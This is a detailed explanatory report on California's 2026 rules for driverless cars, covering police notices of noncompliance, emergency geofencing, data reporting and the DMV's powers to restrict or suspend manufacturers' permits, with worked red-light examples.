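Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars by sending the company an "emergency geofencing message", which marks the area's boundaries electronically. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Officials set how long the closure lasts and can extend it.

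Nuro objected that cars could not reliably leave a zone within two minutes. It wanted the rule to require only that a company promptly acknowledge the message and begin to act on it. The DMV replaced its own wording with similar language from AB 1777, which requires the company to "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes. If the company has told a car to leave by then, it is not in breach even if the car is still stuck behind a fire engine.

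Waymo also persuaded the DMV to narrow the definition of an emergency. The proposed definition included "any risk to public safety", which could have covered almost anything, and the final rules follow the statute instead. The DMV rejected Nuro's request for a single statewide system for sending the messages, saying that cities and emergency services send out information in different ways and that a common system would require large and expensive changes. Waymo may therefore have to deal with many local arrangements.

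The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, feared that a closed zone could keep people from driving home if the rule covered privately owned level 3 cars. The DMV limited the duty to level 4 and 5 vehicles. It also applied the provisions on closed zones only to light-duty vehicles, so they do not cover the heavy trucks that the same package allows on the road.

The DMV also backed down from requiring every driverless car to have a manual override that emergency crews could use. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and the company argued that the requirement could ground its fleet. Under AB 1777, emergency crews must have access to an override only if the car has one, and the DMV accepted that it could not require more. Firefighters can therefore drive a stranded Waymo away themselves, but they have to rely on Zoox's staff to move a Zoox.

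San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, objected to another deletion. The proposal would have required an indicator that emergency crews could read from outside the car to tell whether it would stay where it was. The final rules require only a light inside the cabin that shows when the self-driving system is on. The SFMTA said that the law did not require the DMV to remove the other requirements, and that the change made emergencies more dangerous.

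The DMV said it was following the Vehicle Code and leaving vehicle design to NHTSA. Its legal concern was real, because a state that sets its own equipment standards risks a conflict with federal law. But a firefighter about to lay a hose in front of a stopped robotaxi wants to know whether it will move, and a light that shows the software is on does not show that. SB 480, a 2025 law, allows but does not require companies to fit turquoise exterior lamps that show when a car is driving itself.

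The DMV also dropped a proposed requirement directly relevant to what went wrong in the blackout. Companies would have had to describe how quickly they could retrieve a stopped car, how many people they had for the job and where those people were. Waymo argued that these details change constantly and are commercially sensitive. Companies now have to describe only the roles of the staff who deal with stopped cars, though the DMV can still ask for the numbers after an incident.

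The 30-second rule would forbid a 53-minute hold, but it does not guarantee that the person who answers can get the car moving. During the blackout, there were too few remote staff to advise the cars as well as too few people to answer the phone. The rules set no minimum number of staff for either job. A company could comply on an ordinary day and still have too few staff when hundreds of its cars need help at once, which is also when the city most needs the streets clear.

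### Trucks, test miles, safety cases and data

Most of the argument over the package was about issues other than tickets. Developers of autonomous trucks had the most at stake because the old rules kept them out of the state entirely. They can now charge for carrying freight during testing, but robotaxi companies cannot charge for test rides. The new rules bar AVs from doing household moves and from carrying oversize loads, bulk liquids or hazardous materials that need warning placards. The Teamsters later sued over the rules.

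Aurora, Kodiak, Gatik and several others opposed a ban on heavy trucks using roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less. They argued that the ban had no safety basis and that trucks need these roads to reach warehouses. The DMV kept the ban to protect school zones and residential streets, but made an exception for direct routes between places such as depots, warehouses and fuel stations. It also dropped a requirement to list every road in advance.

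Four companies objected to the mileage thresholds for a permit. Kodiak called them arbitrary, Tesla thought they didn't account for how difficult the driving was, and Waabi wanted simulated driving to count. Knight-Swift, a conventional trucking company, thought 500,000 miles was too few. The DMV kept the thresholds as minimums and said it would not rely on them alone. It set a lower threshold of 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles such as campus shuttles.

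The DMV loosened the safety case requirement during the revisions. It first wanted a completed document with the evidence attached, and an update within ten business days of any important change. It ended up requiring only a detailed description of the case and its evidence, which the company submits when it applies or when the DMV asks. The DMV may have outside experts review the description. Waymo suggested not calling such a summary a safety case, because a real one contains the claims and the proprietary evidence, but the DMV kept the name.

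The rules distinguish remote staff who can drive the car from those who only advise it. A remote driver needs a permit and a clean driving record. The DMV had proposed permits for the advisers, called remote assistants, but dropped the idea because the car remains in control and the staff change often. Companies must instead keep records of the assistants' licenses and training. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* applies the same requirements to cars in commercial service, where most of this work now happens.

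The new data reports fill some of the gap that San Francisco complained about in 2023. Companies no longer have to report each time a test car drops out of self-driving mode. The industry had long called that count meaningless because drivers often take over for routine reasons. Companies now report system failures, immobilized cars and mileage instead, monthly during testing and quarterly once the cars are in commercial service. The reports on immobilized cars cover driverless vehicles that a person had to drive, from the seat or remotely. A car that waited several minutes for advice during the blackout and then drove off by itself would apparently not count.

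During testing, companies must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour) while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for half a second. Waymo wanted to raise the braking threshold from 5 to 8 meters per second squared, and estimated that the change would remove over 98% of reports without making the data less useful. The DMV disagreed because it expected the change to leave out many near misses that could give early warning of a problem.

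Waymo's larger proposal was to let experienced companies report how their crash rates compare with those of human drivers, instead of reporting on braking and system switch-offs. The California DMV found the idea "compelling" but rejected it because only a company with a very large fleet has enough crashes for a sound comparison, and the agency wanted information sooner than those statistics would be available. Waymo estimated that complying with the DMV's original proposal would cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years, and Zoox thought the industry's total could exceed $50 million. Both estimates predate the revisions, which removed much of the work.

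The DMV also had to restore wording it had meant to delete from the final text in at least two places, because it had not given the public proper notice of the deletions. One restored provision required companies applying to deploy heavy trucks to drive 100,000 of their driverless test miles in California. The DMV said it might amend both provisions later.

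## How a notice of noncompliance works from July 1, 2026

AB 1777 added the notice of noncompliance to state law as section 38752 of the Vehicle Code. The section's five subsections define the notice, let peace officers issue it, require the manufacturer to pass it on to the DMV, protect the manufacturer's right to dispute it, and postpone all of this until the DMV has issued regulations.

The DMV put the rule in two sections because it regulates testing and commercial service in separate articles. Section 228.42 covers deployed cars such as Waymo's robotaxis, and section 227.68, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, covers test cars. The wording is almost identical, except that section 228.42 ends with a clause under which a notice does not excuse anyone from other reporting duties. For example, if a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a van, its company must report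 the crash as well as pass on the notice. The same is true for a test car, because each article has its own section on crash reports, so the extra clause probably changes nothing.

### Who can issue a notice, and for what

Any peace officer, as defined in the Penal Code, can issue a notice. This includes campus and transit police but ordinarily not firefighters. The statute allows a notice "upon observing an alleged violation", so if a firefighter sees a robotaxi drive over a hose, a police officer can issue a notice only if they saw it too. Both the statute and the regulation use the word "may", so an officer can instead let the car go and speak to the company.

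A notice of noncompliance applies only to a violation that happened while the car was driving itself, or in the statute's words, "while the autonomous technology is engaged". The California DMV calls this "autonomous mode", meaning that the automated driving system is performing the driving task. That task includes steering, braking, signaling and watching the road, but not choosing the destination.

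The notice goes to the manufacturer because it "is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior," DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

### Why the law lay dormant until 2026

Section 38752 has been in the Vehicle Code since January 1, 2025, but officers could not use it for the first 18 months because it depended on regulations from the DMV. The delay made sense because the statute requires the DMV to give manufacturers a way to submit notices, and at the start of 2025 there was no final form, no system for receiving notices, and no rule on how an officer would get a notice to a company whose car had nobody in it.

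Both versions of the DMV's regulation begin "Commencing July 1, 2026". On a literal reading, the statute became operative in the spring, as soon as the DMV had issued its regulations, but the official form and the procedure for using it date from July 1. The Assembly staff's paper gives the start date as January 1, 2026, when the DMV was still between its two rounds of revisions.

### The form

The notice is a form called OL 325, which police agencies order from the DMV. According to the California DMV's *Law Enforcement Resources*, an agency sends a request on its letterhead by mail, fax or email, giving the number of forms it wants and a street address for delivery. The DMV fills the order if it has forms available.

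The officer must record at least six things on the form:

- confirmation that the autonomous technology was engaged
- the alleged violation
- the date
- the time
- the location
- the car's license plate number

The statute lists the last five. Its definition of a notice includes the technology being engaged, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that. The DMV added a requirement that the officer confirm it, which is easy when the car is empty but can be very hard when someone is in the driver's seat.

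The form has fields for much more than the minimum information. Companies copy its contents into an electronic template, the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Template* (2025), which follows the form section by section.

| Section of the form | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Date, time and GPS coordinates of the incident |
| 2 | Year, make, model, license plate, vehicle identification number and AV manufacturer |
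| 3 | Name, license number, state and birth date of the human driver, or an entry that there was none |
| 4 | Name and company of the person the officer dealt with, or an entry that there was no interaction |
| 5 | What happened to the car afterward: parked, towed, driven away by a named person, or something else |
| 6 | Description of the driving, and whether the notice has priority |
| 7 | Agency, officer's name, badge number and signature, and whether the officer left a copy with the car |

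The template has separate entries for the make and the AV manufacturer, so an officer can name Waymo for a van that Zeekr built. It takes coordinates to four decimal places, which locates a car to within about ten meters.

The template has no separate column for two of the six required items: the section of the Vehicle Code that the car allegedly broke, and the officer's confirmation that the car was driving itself. A company can enter these only in the general description of the driving. To count how many notices concern red lights and how many concern blocked crosswalks, somebody at the DMV may have to read the descriptions one at a time.

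San Francisco had warned about this kind of problem in a joint letter from its police, fire and transport agencies in June 2025. In it, the SFMTA complained that the draft form relied heavily on written description but left very little space for it. The agencies wanted checkboxes, as on the TR-130, the ticket that officers write for human drivers. They also asked the DMV to go through the form with police from cities where driverless cars operate. They wanted a notice to be as easy to write as an ordinary ticket, with no added cost or burden to deter officers. The DMV clarified some labels. After the agencies asked what the first option under "Disposition of the Vehicle" meant, the DMV changed it from "Not present in the vehicle" to "No Human Driver". But officers still have to describe the driving in free text.

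### From the officer to the DMV

After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an industry memo effective July 1, adds that the officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming. The company then submits the notice to the DMV online.

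An officer who did not stop the car, perhaps because the officer was on foot or the car drove on, has 72 hours from the incident to send copies of the notice to the DMV and the manufacturer.

This assumes that the officer knows which manufacturer to write to. San Francisco asked whether the DMV would supply the manufacturer's name when a car fails to stop and the officer has only a plate number. A robotaxi with a logo on its doors is easy to identify, but an unmarked test car or a privately owned level 3 sedan might not be. The DMV's rules require an AV's registration card to identify the car as autonomous, but this is less useful when the car doesn't stop and the officer can't see the card.

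After a traffic stop, the California DMV may not receive the officer's own form from the company. The regulation requires "the notice and/or information related to the incident", and the DMV explained that the company submits the form's contents, for example digitally. In practice, the company retypes the officer's notes into the template and enters "yes" or "no" for whether the officer signed. The DMV therefore judges the company's car using the company's transcription of the officer's account. Misleading the DMV is a ground for suspending a permit, so altering the notes would be unwise.

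### The deadlines

An officer who sees driving that reasonably suggests "a clear or potential danger or risk of injury to others" can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the manufacturer's deadline from 72 hours to 24. Because the danger need only be "potential", an officer could fairly request priority review for most moving violations. The regulation makes no weekend exception to either deadline.

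Police already had a similar process for dangerous human drivers. Under the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Notice of Priority Re-Examination of Driver*, a deputy fills in a form about a potentially hazardous driver who needs the DMV's immediate attention. A traffic supervisor forwards it, with a copy of the citation or arrest report, to the local DMV driver safety office by the end of the next business day. That deadline is similar to the 24-hour rule for AVs, but the sheriff's department sends the form to the DMV itself instead of relying on the driver to deliver it.

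Marking a notice for priority speeds up only the company's part of the process. An officer who did not stop the car still has 72 hours to send the notice, even if the driving was dangerous.

AB 1777 set no consequence for a company that fails to pass on a notice, but under the California DMV's memo, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke the driverless testing or deployment permit of a company that misses either deadline. The memo does not mention permits for testing with a driver on board, although section 227.68 also applies to those tests.

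### A robotaxi runs a red light

Suppose an empty robotaxi runs a red light at 11:40 on a Friday night, in view of a patrol car. The officer turns on the emergency lights, and the robotaxi pulls over a block later.

By 11:43 the officer has looked inside, found nobody, and begun talking to the company's remote staff. The officer can use the car's voice link or the company's emergency telephone line. Section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which CounselStack reproduces, requires the company to keep that line available whenever one of its AVs is on a public road. The officer gives a name and department, explains the reason for the stop, and says a notice will follow.

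The officer then fills in the form, noting in section 3 only that the driver's seat was empty and entering the remote employee's name in section 4. Because a car with a green light had to brake hard to avoid the robotaxi, the officer marks the notice for priority review. At 11:55 the officer puts the notice with the registration papers and leaves. Section 228.42 does not take the robotaxi out of service, so it could pick up its next passenger at midnight with the notice still in the car.

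The statute gives the company 72 hours from "issuance", here until 11:55 on Monday night, unless the DMV sets a different period. The DMV's regulation counts from receipt instead, which the statute allows, so the two texts do not conflict. But the regulation does not define receipt, and it is unclear when a company receives a notice left in an empty car. One could argue that the company received it at 11:55 on Friday, when the officer put it in the company's own car, in the spot the company had chosen, or that the company receives nothing until an employee picks up the paper.

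The DMV has accepted that a company may never receive a notice. This suggests that leaving a notice in the car doesn't by itself count as receipt, because if it did, a company would almost always receive one after a stop. But the DMV may have been thinking mainly of notices lost in the mail, so this isn't conclusive.

If receipt requires an employee to have the notice in hand, the deadline depends on when someone finds it.

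| What happens to the notice | Priority deadline (24 hours) | Ordinary deadline (72 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| The clock runs from issuance, at 11:55 p.m. Friday | 11:55 p.m. Saturday | 11:55 p.m. Monday |
| A company representative takes it at the scene at 12:30 a.m. Saturday | 12:30 a.m. Sunday | 12:30 a.m. Tuesday |
| A depot technician finds it at 6 a.m. Saturday | 6 a.m. Sunday | 6 a.m. Tuesday |
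| Nobody looks until 10 a.m. Monday | 10 a.m. Tuesday | 10 a.m. Thursday |
| There was no stop, and a mailed copy arrives at 10 a.m. Thursday | 10 a.m. Friday | 10 a.m. Sunday |

Mail delays show why the industry wanted the deadline to run from receipt instead of issuance. If it ran from issuance, a mailed priority notice that an officer wrote on Friday night would be more than four days overdue by the time the company opened it. Counting from receipt does the DMV little harm in that case, because the officer must also send the DMV a copy.

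The argument for counting from receipt is much weaker for a traffic stop, because the company's remote staff spoke to the officer within minutes and know which car holds the notice. The DMV has no copy of its own after a stop, so a slow search of the car delays it. The DMV could have counted from issuance for stops and from receipt for mailed notices. The regulation accepts "information related to the incident", so a conscientious company could apparently report what its remote staff learned before anyone retrieves the notice from the car.

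### The data behind a notice

A notice gives the DMV only what an officer saw, but under Section 228.42 the DMV can also ask the company for technical information about the sensors, the car's speed and acceleration, the software's braking and steering commands, and camera footage marked with the objects the software was tracking. In the red-light example, this could show whether the software classified the light as green, detected the red too late to stop, or did not detect the light at all.

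The list also includes audio and video from the start of the stop until the company receives the notice. That footage would show how the car and the remote staff responded to the officer, but it starts after the violation. The DMV can still demand earlier footage, because the list gives only examples. The DMV can also ask for plots of distance and speed relative to objects "in the collision path". This phrase, which also appears in the section on crash reports, fits some traffic violations poorly and means little when a car runs a red light at an empty intersection.

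The earlier data is less certain to still exist. Manufacturers must certify that their cars store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and they must keep that data for three years. Section 228.42 has no equivalent requirement for traffic violations. After a stop, the manufacturer has good reason to save its recordings, but a mailed notice may arrive a week after a violation the manufacturer never noticed. The section also sets no deadline for answering the DMV's request.

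The DMV has a separate power to ask about incidents. The deployment rules give running a red light as an example of unsafe driving that may call for a faster answer if the DMV believes there may be an imminent hazard. The testing rules don't include that example, and the relevant sentence is incomplete, ending with "any other incidents indicating an imminent".

### Disputing a notice

Under section 38752, a notice creates no presumption against the car, and the company can contest "the nature or occurrence" of the violation. If the notice is for running a red light, the company could deny the occurrence by sending the DMV footage that shows the light was still yellow. It could dispute the nature of the violation by showing that the car entered the intersection to get out of an ambulance's way.

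Unlike a human driver's ticket, a notice of noncompliance does not end in a conviction or a dismissal. It remains an officer's allegation even if the company agrees with all of it. Anyone who uses the number of notices to judge how well a company's cars drive is therefore counting allegations that may never have been ruled on.

### Cases that don't fit neatly

An officer may have trouble telling a level 2 car, whose driver gets an ordinary ticket, from a level 3 car that looks much the same, though the registration card should help. If the officer writes a notice for a level 2 car by mistake, it has no legal basis, because the statute covers only AVs. The carmaker may also have no interaction plan for that model, in which case the officer would have no designated place to leave the notice and no listed address to mail it to.

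A test car with a safety driver counts as an AV, because the California DMV's definition of a test vehicle applies whether or not somebody on board is monitoring it. An officer can therefore issue a notice if the software was driving. It is less clear whether the officer can also ticket the test driver. The rules call for test drivers to supervise the system and be able to take over immediately, and one who lets the car run a red light looks much like a careless motorist. San Francisco's 2023 police directive allowed officers to cite the safety driver. But the DMV's rules define "driver" as the person in control when the car is not in autonomous mode. That definition applies only to the DMV's own AV rules, so a traffic court need not follow it.

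An earlier version of the California Legislature's *AB1777* clearly divided responsibility between the company and the test driver, but the final law does not. Neither section 38752 nor the DMV's regulations prohibits an officer from issuing a notice to the company and a ticket to the test driver for the same red-light violation.

A company can get a notice for what its car does on a remote assistant's advice, because the software is still driving. But if a remote driver has taken over the whole driving task, the car is not in autonomous mode, because the automated system is no longer driving. The car is also not in what the DMV calls "conventional mode", which requires a driver physically in the driver's seat. Under these definitions, a notice may not apply when a remote driver steers an empty car through a red light.

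An officer could try to ticket the remote driver, who must hold a driver's license, but that person may be far away. In 2025, San Francisco's agencies objected to the DMV dropping a requirement that remote drivers be in California. They asked how police would interview someone in another state or country, or check whether that person was sober.

Suppose no officer saw the red-light violation, but a pedestrian filmed it and posted the video. An officer who watches the video the next morning has probably not "observed" the violation in the statute's sense. The regulation lets officers issue a notice without a traffic stop, but it still refers to an officer who "observes" the violation. The pedestrian may still get the California DMV's attention without involving the police, because section 228.44 lets the DMV demand information from a company after a credible report from the public or on a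 publicly accessible platform. However, the company has no 72-hour duty to report what the video shows.

To close a similar gap for automated cameras, San Francisco's agencies proposed that companies send the DMV a monthly report of every citation from red-light, speed, bus-lane and bus-stop cameras, with the location and a copy of each citation. The final section on notices doesn't include this requirement, so a robotaxi company could receive many camera citations without receiving any notices of noncompliance.

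Parking violations mostly still fall under the older rules. An officer cannot issue a notice for a car parked with its automated system off. If a robotaxi waits in a red zone with the system engaged, a peace officer who sees it could probably issue a notice, because choosing where to stop is arguably part of driving. City parking officers usually are not peace officers, so they could not issue a notice, but they can write a parking ticket, which, unlike a notice, carries a fine. If a moving robotaxi has a broken tail light, a police officer can either cite the registered owner, as before 2026, or issue a notice, since notices cover any violation of the Vehicle Code.

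The most difficult case may be a level 3 car with its owner in the driver's seat. If the car runs a red light, the officer has to confirm that the automated system was engaged at that moment. San Francisco's agencies pointed out that the indicator inside the cabin shows only whether the system is on at the time of the stop. If the owner took the wheel to pull over, the indicator will be off even though the system was driving when the car ran the red light.

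Asking the owner whether a person or the car was driving doesn't help the officer much. An ordinary ticket brings a fine and usually a point, while a notice carries no penalty for the owner, so a guilty driver has good reason to blame the car. The manufacturer has an incentive to blame the driver. The car's records could settle this, but the officer does not have them at the roadside, and section 228.42 lets the DMV demand them only in connection with a notice that an officer has already issued.

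An officer who cannot confirm that the system was on should probably write an ordinary ticket. The owner can then try to prove in court that the software was driving. If the judge agrees and dismisses the ticket, the owner faces no penalty, and the manufacturer will not have received a notice. The regulation provides no procedure for issuing one months after the stop.

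## What the DMV can do after a notice

The DMV does not have to act when it receives a notice of noncompliance. It can send the manufacturer a Preliminary Information Notice, send a fuller Request for Information, restrict the manufacturer's permit, or suspend or revoke the permit. It can take these steps in any order, so it could restrict a permit without first requesting information, or request information and then take no further action. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says the notice is meant to inform the department of an alleged violation so that it can investigate and discuss the matter with the manufacturer.

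These powers over deployed cars come from Article 3.8. Article 3.7 gives the DMV similar powers over test cars.

### Asking questions

After a company receives a notice of noncompliance from police, the California DMV can send it a Preliminary Information Notice. Section 228.44 of the DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists this as one of seven occasions for a Preliminary Information Notice. The DMV can ask for footage, the car's software version, the causes of the incident, and what the company has done to stop it from happening again.

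The DMV can also ask the company to identify "all incidents of the type described". This may be the most useful request on the list, because a notice of noncompliance records only one violation that an officer saw, while the answer could cover the whole fleet. But the company has to be able to find the other incidents, and that may require searching the recordings, because a car that misidentified a red light as green would not have logged a violation.

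The DMV can use a Request for Information, under section 228.46, for a more in-depth review. The section does not mention notices of noncompliance, but it covers Vehicle Code violations and safety problems that government agencies report, so a red-light notice would qualify. The DMV can ask for almost exactly the same information as in a preliminary notice, though the request calls for "all" contributing factors instead of "any."

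The DMV originally proposed default deadlines of 72 hours for answering a preliminary notice and ten days for answering a full request. Manufacturers objected that they could not investigate an incident properly in that time. The final rules require only a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time, which the DMV takes to mean being timely, cooperative and diligent. The DMV can demand a faster answer to a preliminary notice if it believes there may be an imminent hazard, but Section 228.46 has no such provision for a full request.

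The DMV can suspend the permit of a company that answers late or not at all. Lateness is harder to prove without fixed deadlines. The DMV will presumably put a date in its letter, but a company that misses it could argue that the date was unreasonable. A misleading answer is riskier for the company, because the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a manufacturer has misrepresented safety information, as the DMV accused Cruise of doing in 2023.

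### Restricting a permit

Under section 228.22, the DMV can take "incremental enforcement measures" when a problem does not call for a full suspension. It can order a company to:

- run fewer cars a day in a particular area
- keep its cars out of certain places, off certain types of road, or off the road in certain weather
- operate for fewer hours
- put a test driver or support person in each car

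The list is open-ended, so the DMV could also impose a lower top speed. In 2023 the DMV had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet, but it can now order such a cut. The list also includes limits by road type, and CBS News reported that the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026.

The DMV can tailor a restriction to the fault. If a company's cars misread traffic lights only in heavy rain, the DMV can keep them off the road when it rains and let the service run normally otherwise. But some restrictions are nearly as severe as a suspension. If the DMV required a person in every car, a company with 1,000 cars running around the clock would have to fill 3,000 eight-hour shifts a day and would lose most of the commercial benefit of driverless taxis.

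To get a restriction lifted, the company sends the DMV data describing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The DMV added a similar provision for suspensions and revocations after manufacturers complained that they had no clear way to return to the road once they had fixed a fault. The rules do not say what evidence is enough or how quickly the DMV must decide, so a company that has fixed the problem could still wait for weeks.

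Section 228.24 also requires the company, after a suspension, revocation or restriction, to "cease all further deployments of affected autonomous vehicles" until the DMV has verified its account of the fix. Read literally, this would turn every restriction into a suspension of the cars it covers. The DMV presumably means that the company must stop only what the restriction forbids, since restrictions would otherwise be pointless.

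### Thirty days' notice, or none

The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit. In certain cases, such as an imminent hazard, it can act at once.

| | With 30 days' notice | Immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds most relevant to traffic violations | Unreasonable risk; breach of the deployment rules; failure to answer the DMV's questions | Imminent hazard; misrepresented safety information; an open federal recall of the self-driving system |
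| Company's deadline to request a hearing | 10 days after receiving the order, if it wants a hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days after receiving the order |
| When the DMV must hold the hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
| Before the hearing decision | The company can operate as before | The order is in force |

Under the rules, asking for a hearing does not by itself delay an order. But if the DMV has given 30 days' notice and has not held the hearing and reached a decision by the end of that period, it must postpone the order until it does. A company that asks in time can therefore keep operating normally until the DMV has heard its case. A company under an immediate order has no such protection and could wait nearly four weeks for a hearing while the order is in effect.

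The DMV's director, or a DMV employee the director appoints, conducts the hearing. The hearing is limited to the grounds listed in section 228.24. Section 228.22 lets the DMV restrict a permit in very general terms, but if the company contests a restriction, the DMV has to connect it to one of those grounds.

The old rules were tougher on companies in one respect, because they required a company under immediate suspension to "show cause why the suspension should not be continued". This requirement appears in a marked-up copy of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which runs the old and new wording together, but not in the clean text of the final rules. The hearing now follows the state's general law on administrative hearings, as far as that law applies, and the company no longer starts with an express duty to justify its return to the road.

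### Why no number of notices is enough

Section 228.24 lists ten grounds on which the DMV can act with 30 days' notice and nine on which it can act immediately. Neither list includes a traffic violation or a notice of noncompliance, so a company does not automatically lose any part of its permit, however many notices it receives.

Human drivers get points for convictions, and four points in a year create a presumption of negligence, so the DMV does not have to explain why the driver is dangerous. Notices to a robotaxi company are allegations and create no such presumption. If the company disputes them, the DMV has to show what happened and explain why it meets one of the listed grounds.

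The most natural ground for DMV action is that the cars pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The rules do not define "unreasonable", so the DMV has broad discretion. It could base its decision on how often the cars make the mistake, how dangerous the mistake is, or how long the company has known about it.

However, this ground is poorly drafted, because it refers to "the conduct of autonomous vehicle testing on public roads" although Article 3.8 is about cars that have finished testing. A company's lawyer could argue that it does not apply to a commercial robotaxi. That argument would probably fail, because it would leave the clause with almost no effect in the article where the DMV put it. Section 228.22 has the same mistake in its paragraph on immediate restrictions, but there it is harmless, since section 228.24 separately allows an immediate restriction when the "deployment"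 of the cars poses an imminent hazard.

The DMV could also argue that the company has broken the deployment rules. This is simple if the company forwarded a notice late, but harder if the only complaint is that a car ran a red light, because the rules do not directly require the company's cars to stop at red lights. They require the company to certify that it *designed* the system to obey traffic law, except when breaking the law makes people safer. A well-designed system can still fail occasionally, so one mistake does not prove that the certificate was false, though a dozen identical mistakes would be much better evidence that it was.

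The company must also certify that it will update the software as necessary to improve safety. If it learns in January that its cars misread a certain kind of signal and has done nothing by June, the DMV can say that the company broke this promise, regardless of the original design. Such a case depends more on how the company responded than on how many notices it received.

A company that responds properly to a notice may give the DMV another ground for suspending its permit. If the company decides that the fault is a safety defect and reports it to NHTSA, it must send the DMV a copy of the report the same day. While a recall of the self-driving system is open, the DMV can immediately suspend the permit for the recalled cars. The DMV doesn't have to use this power, and using it against companies that report faults promptly would give others a reason to delay.

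### What an imminent hazard is

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" that someone may suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury may get worse, if the cars keep operating as they are until the DMV can finish investigating. The definition also applies to deployed cars, and the DMV says it matches thresholds that the US Department of Transportation uses.

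The danger therefore has to be both serious and urgent. A fault that makes cars run red lights at 35 miles per hour could kill someone before the DMV has investigated, while a car that blocks a bus lane every morning is unlikely to injure anyone severely in that time.

Not every red-light violation is an imminent hazard. If a car crept through a red light at an empty intersection because of a mapping error, and the company corrected the map the next day, the dangerous condition would be gone. A company's best defense against an immediate order is usually to remove the danger before the DMV acts, for example by keeping its cars away from the signals they misread.

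Before 2026, the DMV could suspend a deployment permit immediately if it decided from the cars' performance that they were "not safe for the public's operation". This was one of its grounds for suspending Cruise. The new test is narrower because it requires a likelihood of severe injury in the near future. The DMV could probably still have suspended Cruise immediately under this test, because one of Cruise's cars had made a severe injury worse and the rest of the fleet was still driving. In a less extreme case, the DMV may now have to give 30 days' notice instead of acting at once.

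### When a company wants to expand

A deployment permit does not expire. It lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so there is no renewal date at which the DMV has to review a company's notices. (Testing permits last two years.)

But a robotaxi company needs the DMV's approval each time it wants to enter a new area, use a new type of road, add a vehicle model, change its operating hours, or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The DMV can refuse if it determines that the company's cars pose an unreasonable risk. The company then has 60 days to request a hearing, again before the director or someone the director appoints.

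For a growing company, the DMV's power to refuse an expansion could matter more than the threat of suspension. Refusal leaves existing service in place, so the DMV may find it easier than suspension. The DMV can also ask for more information while an application is pending. A company with many red-light notices therefore has a strong reason to explain them before it applies to serve another city.

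### Three red lights

Suppose the robotaxi that ran a red light did so on the night of Friday, January 8, 2027, and police catch two more of the company's cars running red lights later that month. All three lights were temporary signals at roadworks.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the DMV can decide |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | The company forwards the first notice | Whether to respond at all |
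| January 26 | The DMV has all three notices | Whether to treat them as one problem |
| January 27 | The DMV sends a Preliminary Information Notice and asks for a reply in a week | What to ask, and how much time is reasonable |
| February 3 | The company reports 11 such incidents, including the three that police saw | Whether the danger is urgent enough for an immediate order |
| February 5 | The DMV sends a Request for Information | Whether it needs to know more |
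| February 19 | The company replies that its software sometimes misses portable signals, and that a fix will be ready in April | Whether the risk is unreasonable, and what to do about it |
| March 1 | The company receives 30 days' notice that its cars must avoid roads with portable signals | Whether to restrict the permit, suspend it, or accept a voluntary detour |
| March 11 | The company's last day to request a hearing before the order takes effect | None: if the company asks, the DMV must hold one |
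| March 31 | The restriction takes effect, unless a hearing decision is still pending | None: it must postpone the order until it decides |

The company's reply on February 3 shows that for every violation the police saw, they missed nearly three. Based on that, the DMV could decide that the fault is an imminent hazard and ban the cars from those roads the same day. The company would have until February 8 to request a hearing. If it made the request on the last day, the DMV would have until March 1 to hold the hearing, and the ban would remain in force in the meantime. The ban would protect other road users 56 days earlier than the restriction in the table.

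Both choices are defensible, and the number of notices would be the same in either case. The DMV could point out that a car entering a one-lane work zone against a red light may meet oncoming traffic head-on, and that the company won't have a fix until April. The company could answer that its cars drove slowly through the roadworks, that nobody was hurt in any of the 11 incidents, and that it has already routed its fleet away from those streets.

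Suppose the company installs the fix on April 12 and sends the DMV its test results that afternoon. The DMV could lift the restriction the next day or ask for another month of data on how the cars behave at portable signals.

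## The dispute over a ticket without a fine, and how other places do it

Most news outlets called the notice a ticket when the DMV announced it in April 2026, and some told readers to expect fines. Posky, in *California to Start Ticketing Driverless Cars*, wrote that the state could "fine" manufacturers for traffic violations starting on June 1. NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can't Run from the Law* (2026) gave May 1 as the start date and warned of "stiff penalties" for companies whose cars enter an emergency zone. Both dates are wrong, because police could not use the notice until July 1. The warning of "stiff penalties" is partly right, since the DMV had said it might restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars entered a closed zone, but it had not mentioned a fine.

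Other coverage contradicted itself. Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reported that the citations mirrored the consequences human drivers face, but then that the law defined no specific punishment for companies that accumulate them. KTVU's story mostly described the notice correctly, but its headline was *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The California DMV is partly to blame, because its press release said police could "cite" companies for moving violations and left out that the citation carried no fine.

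The DMV was clearer in its replies to reporters. In a statement carried by The Washington Times (2026), it said it would investigate after a notice and determine "what remediation, if any, is required". If the manufacturer could not fix the problem, the DMV might restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. Groveman, the DMV's spokesperson, said in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* that repeated noncompliance could also lead to such action.

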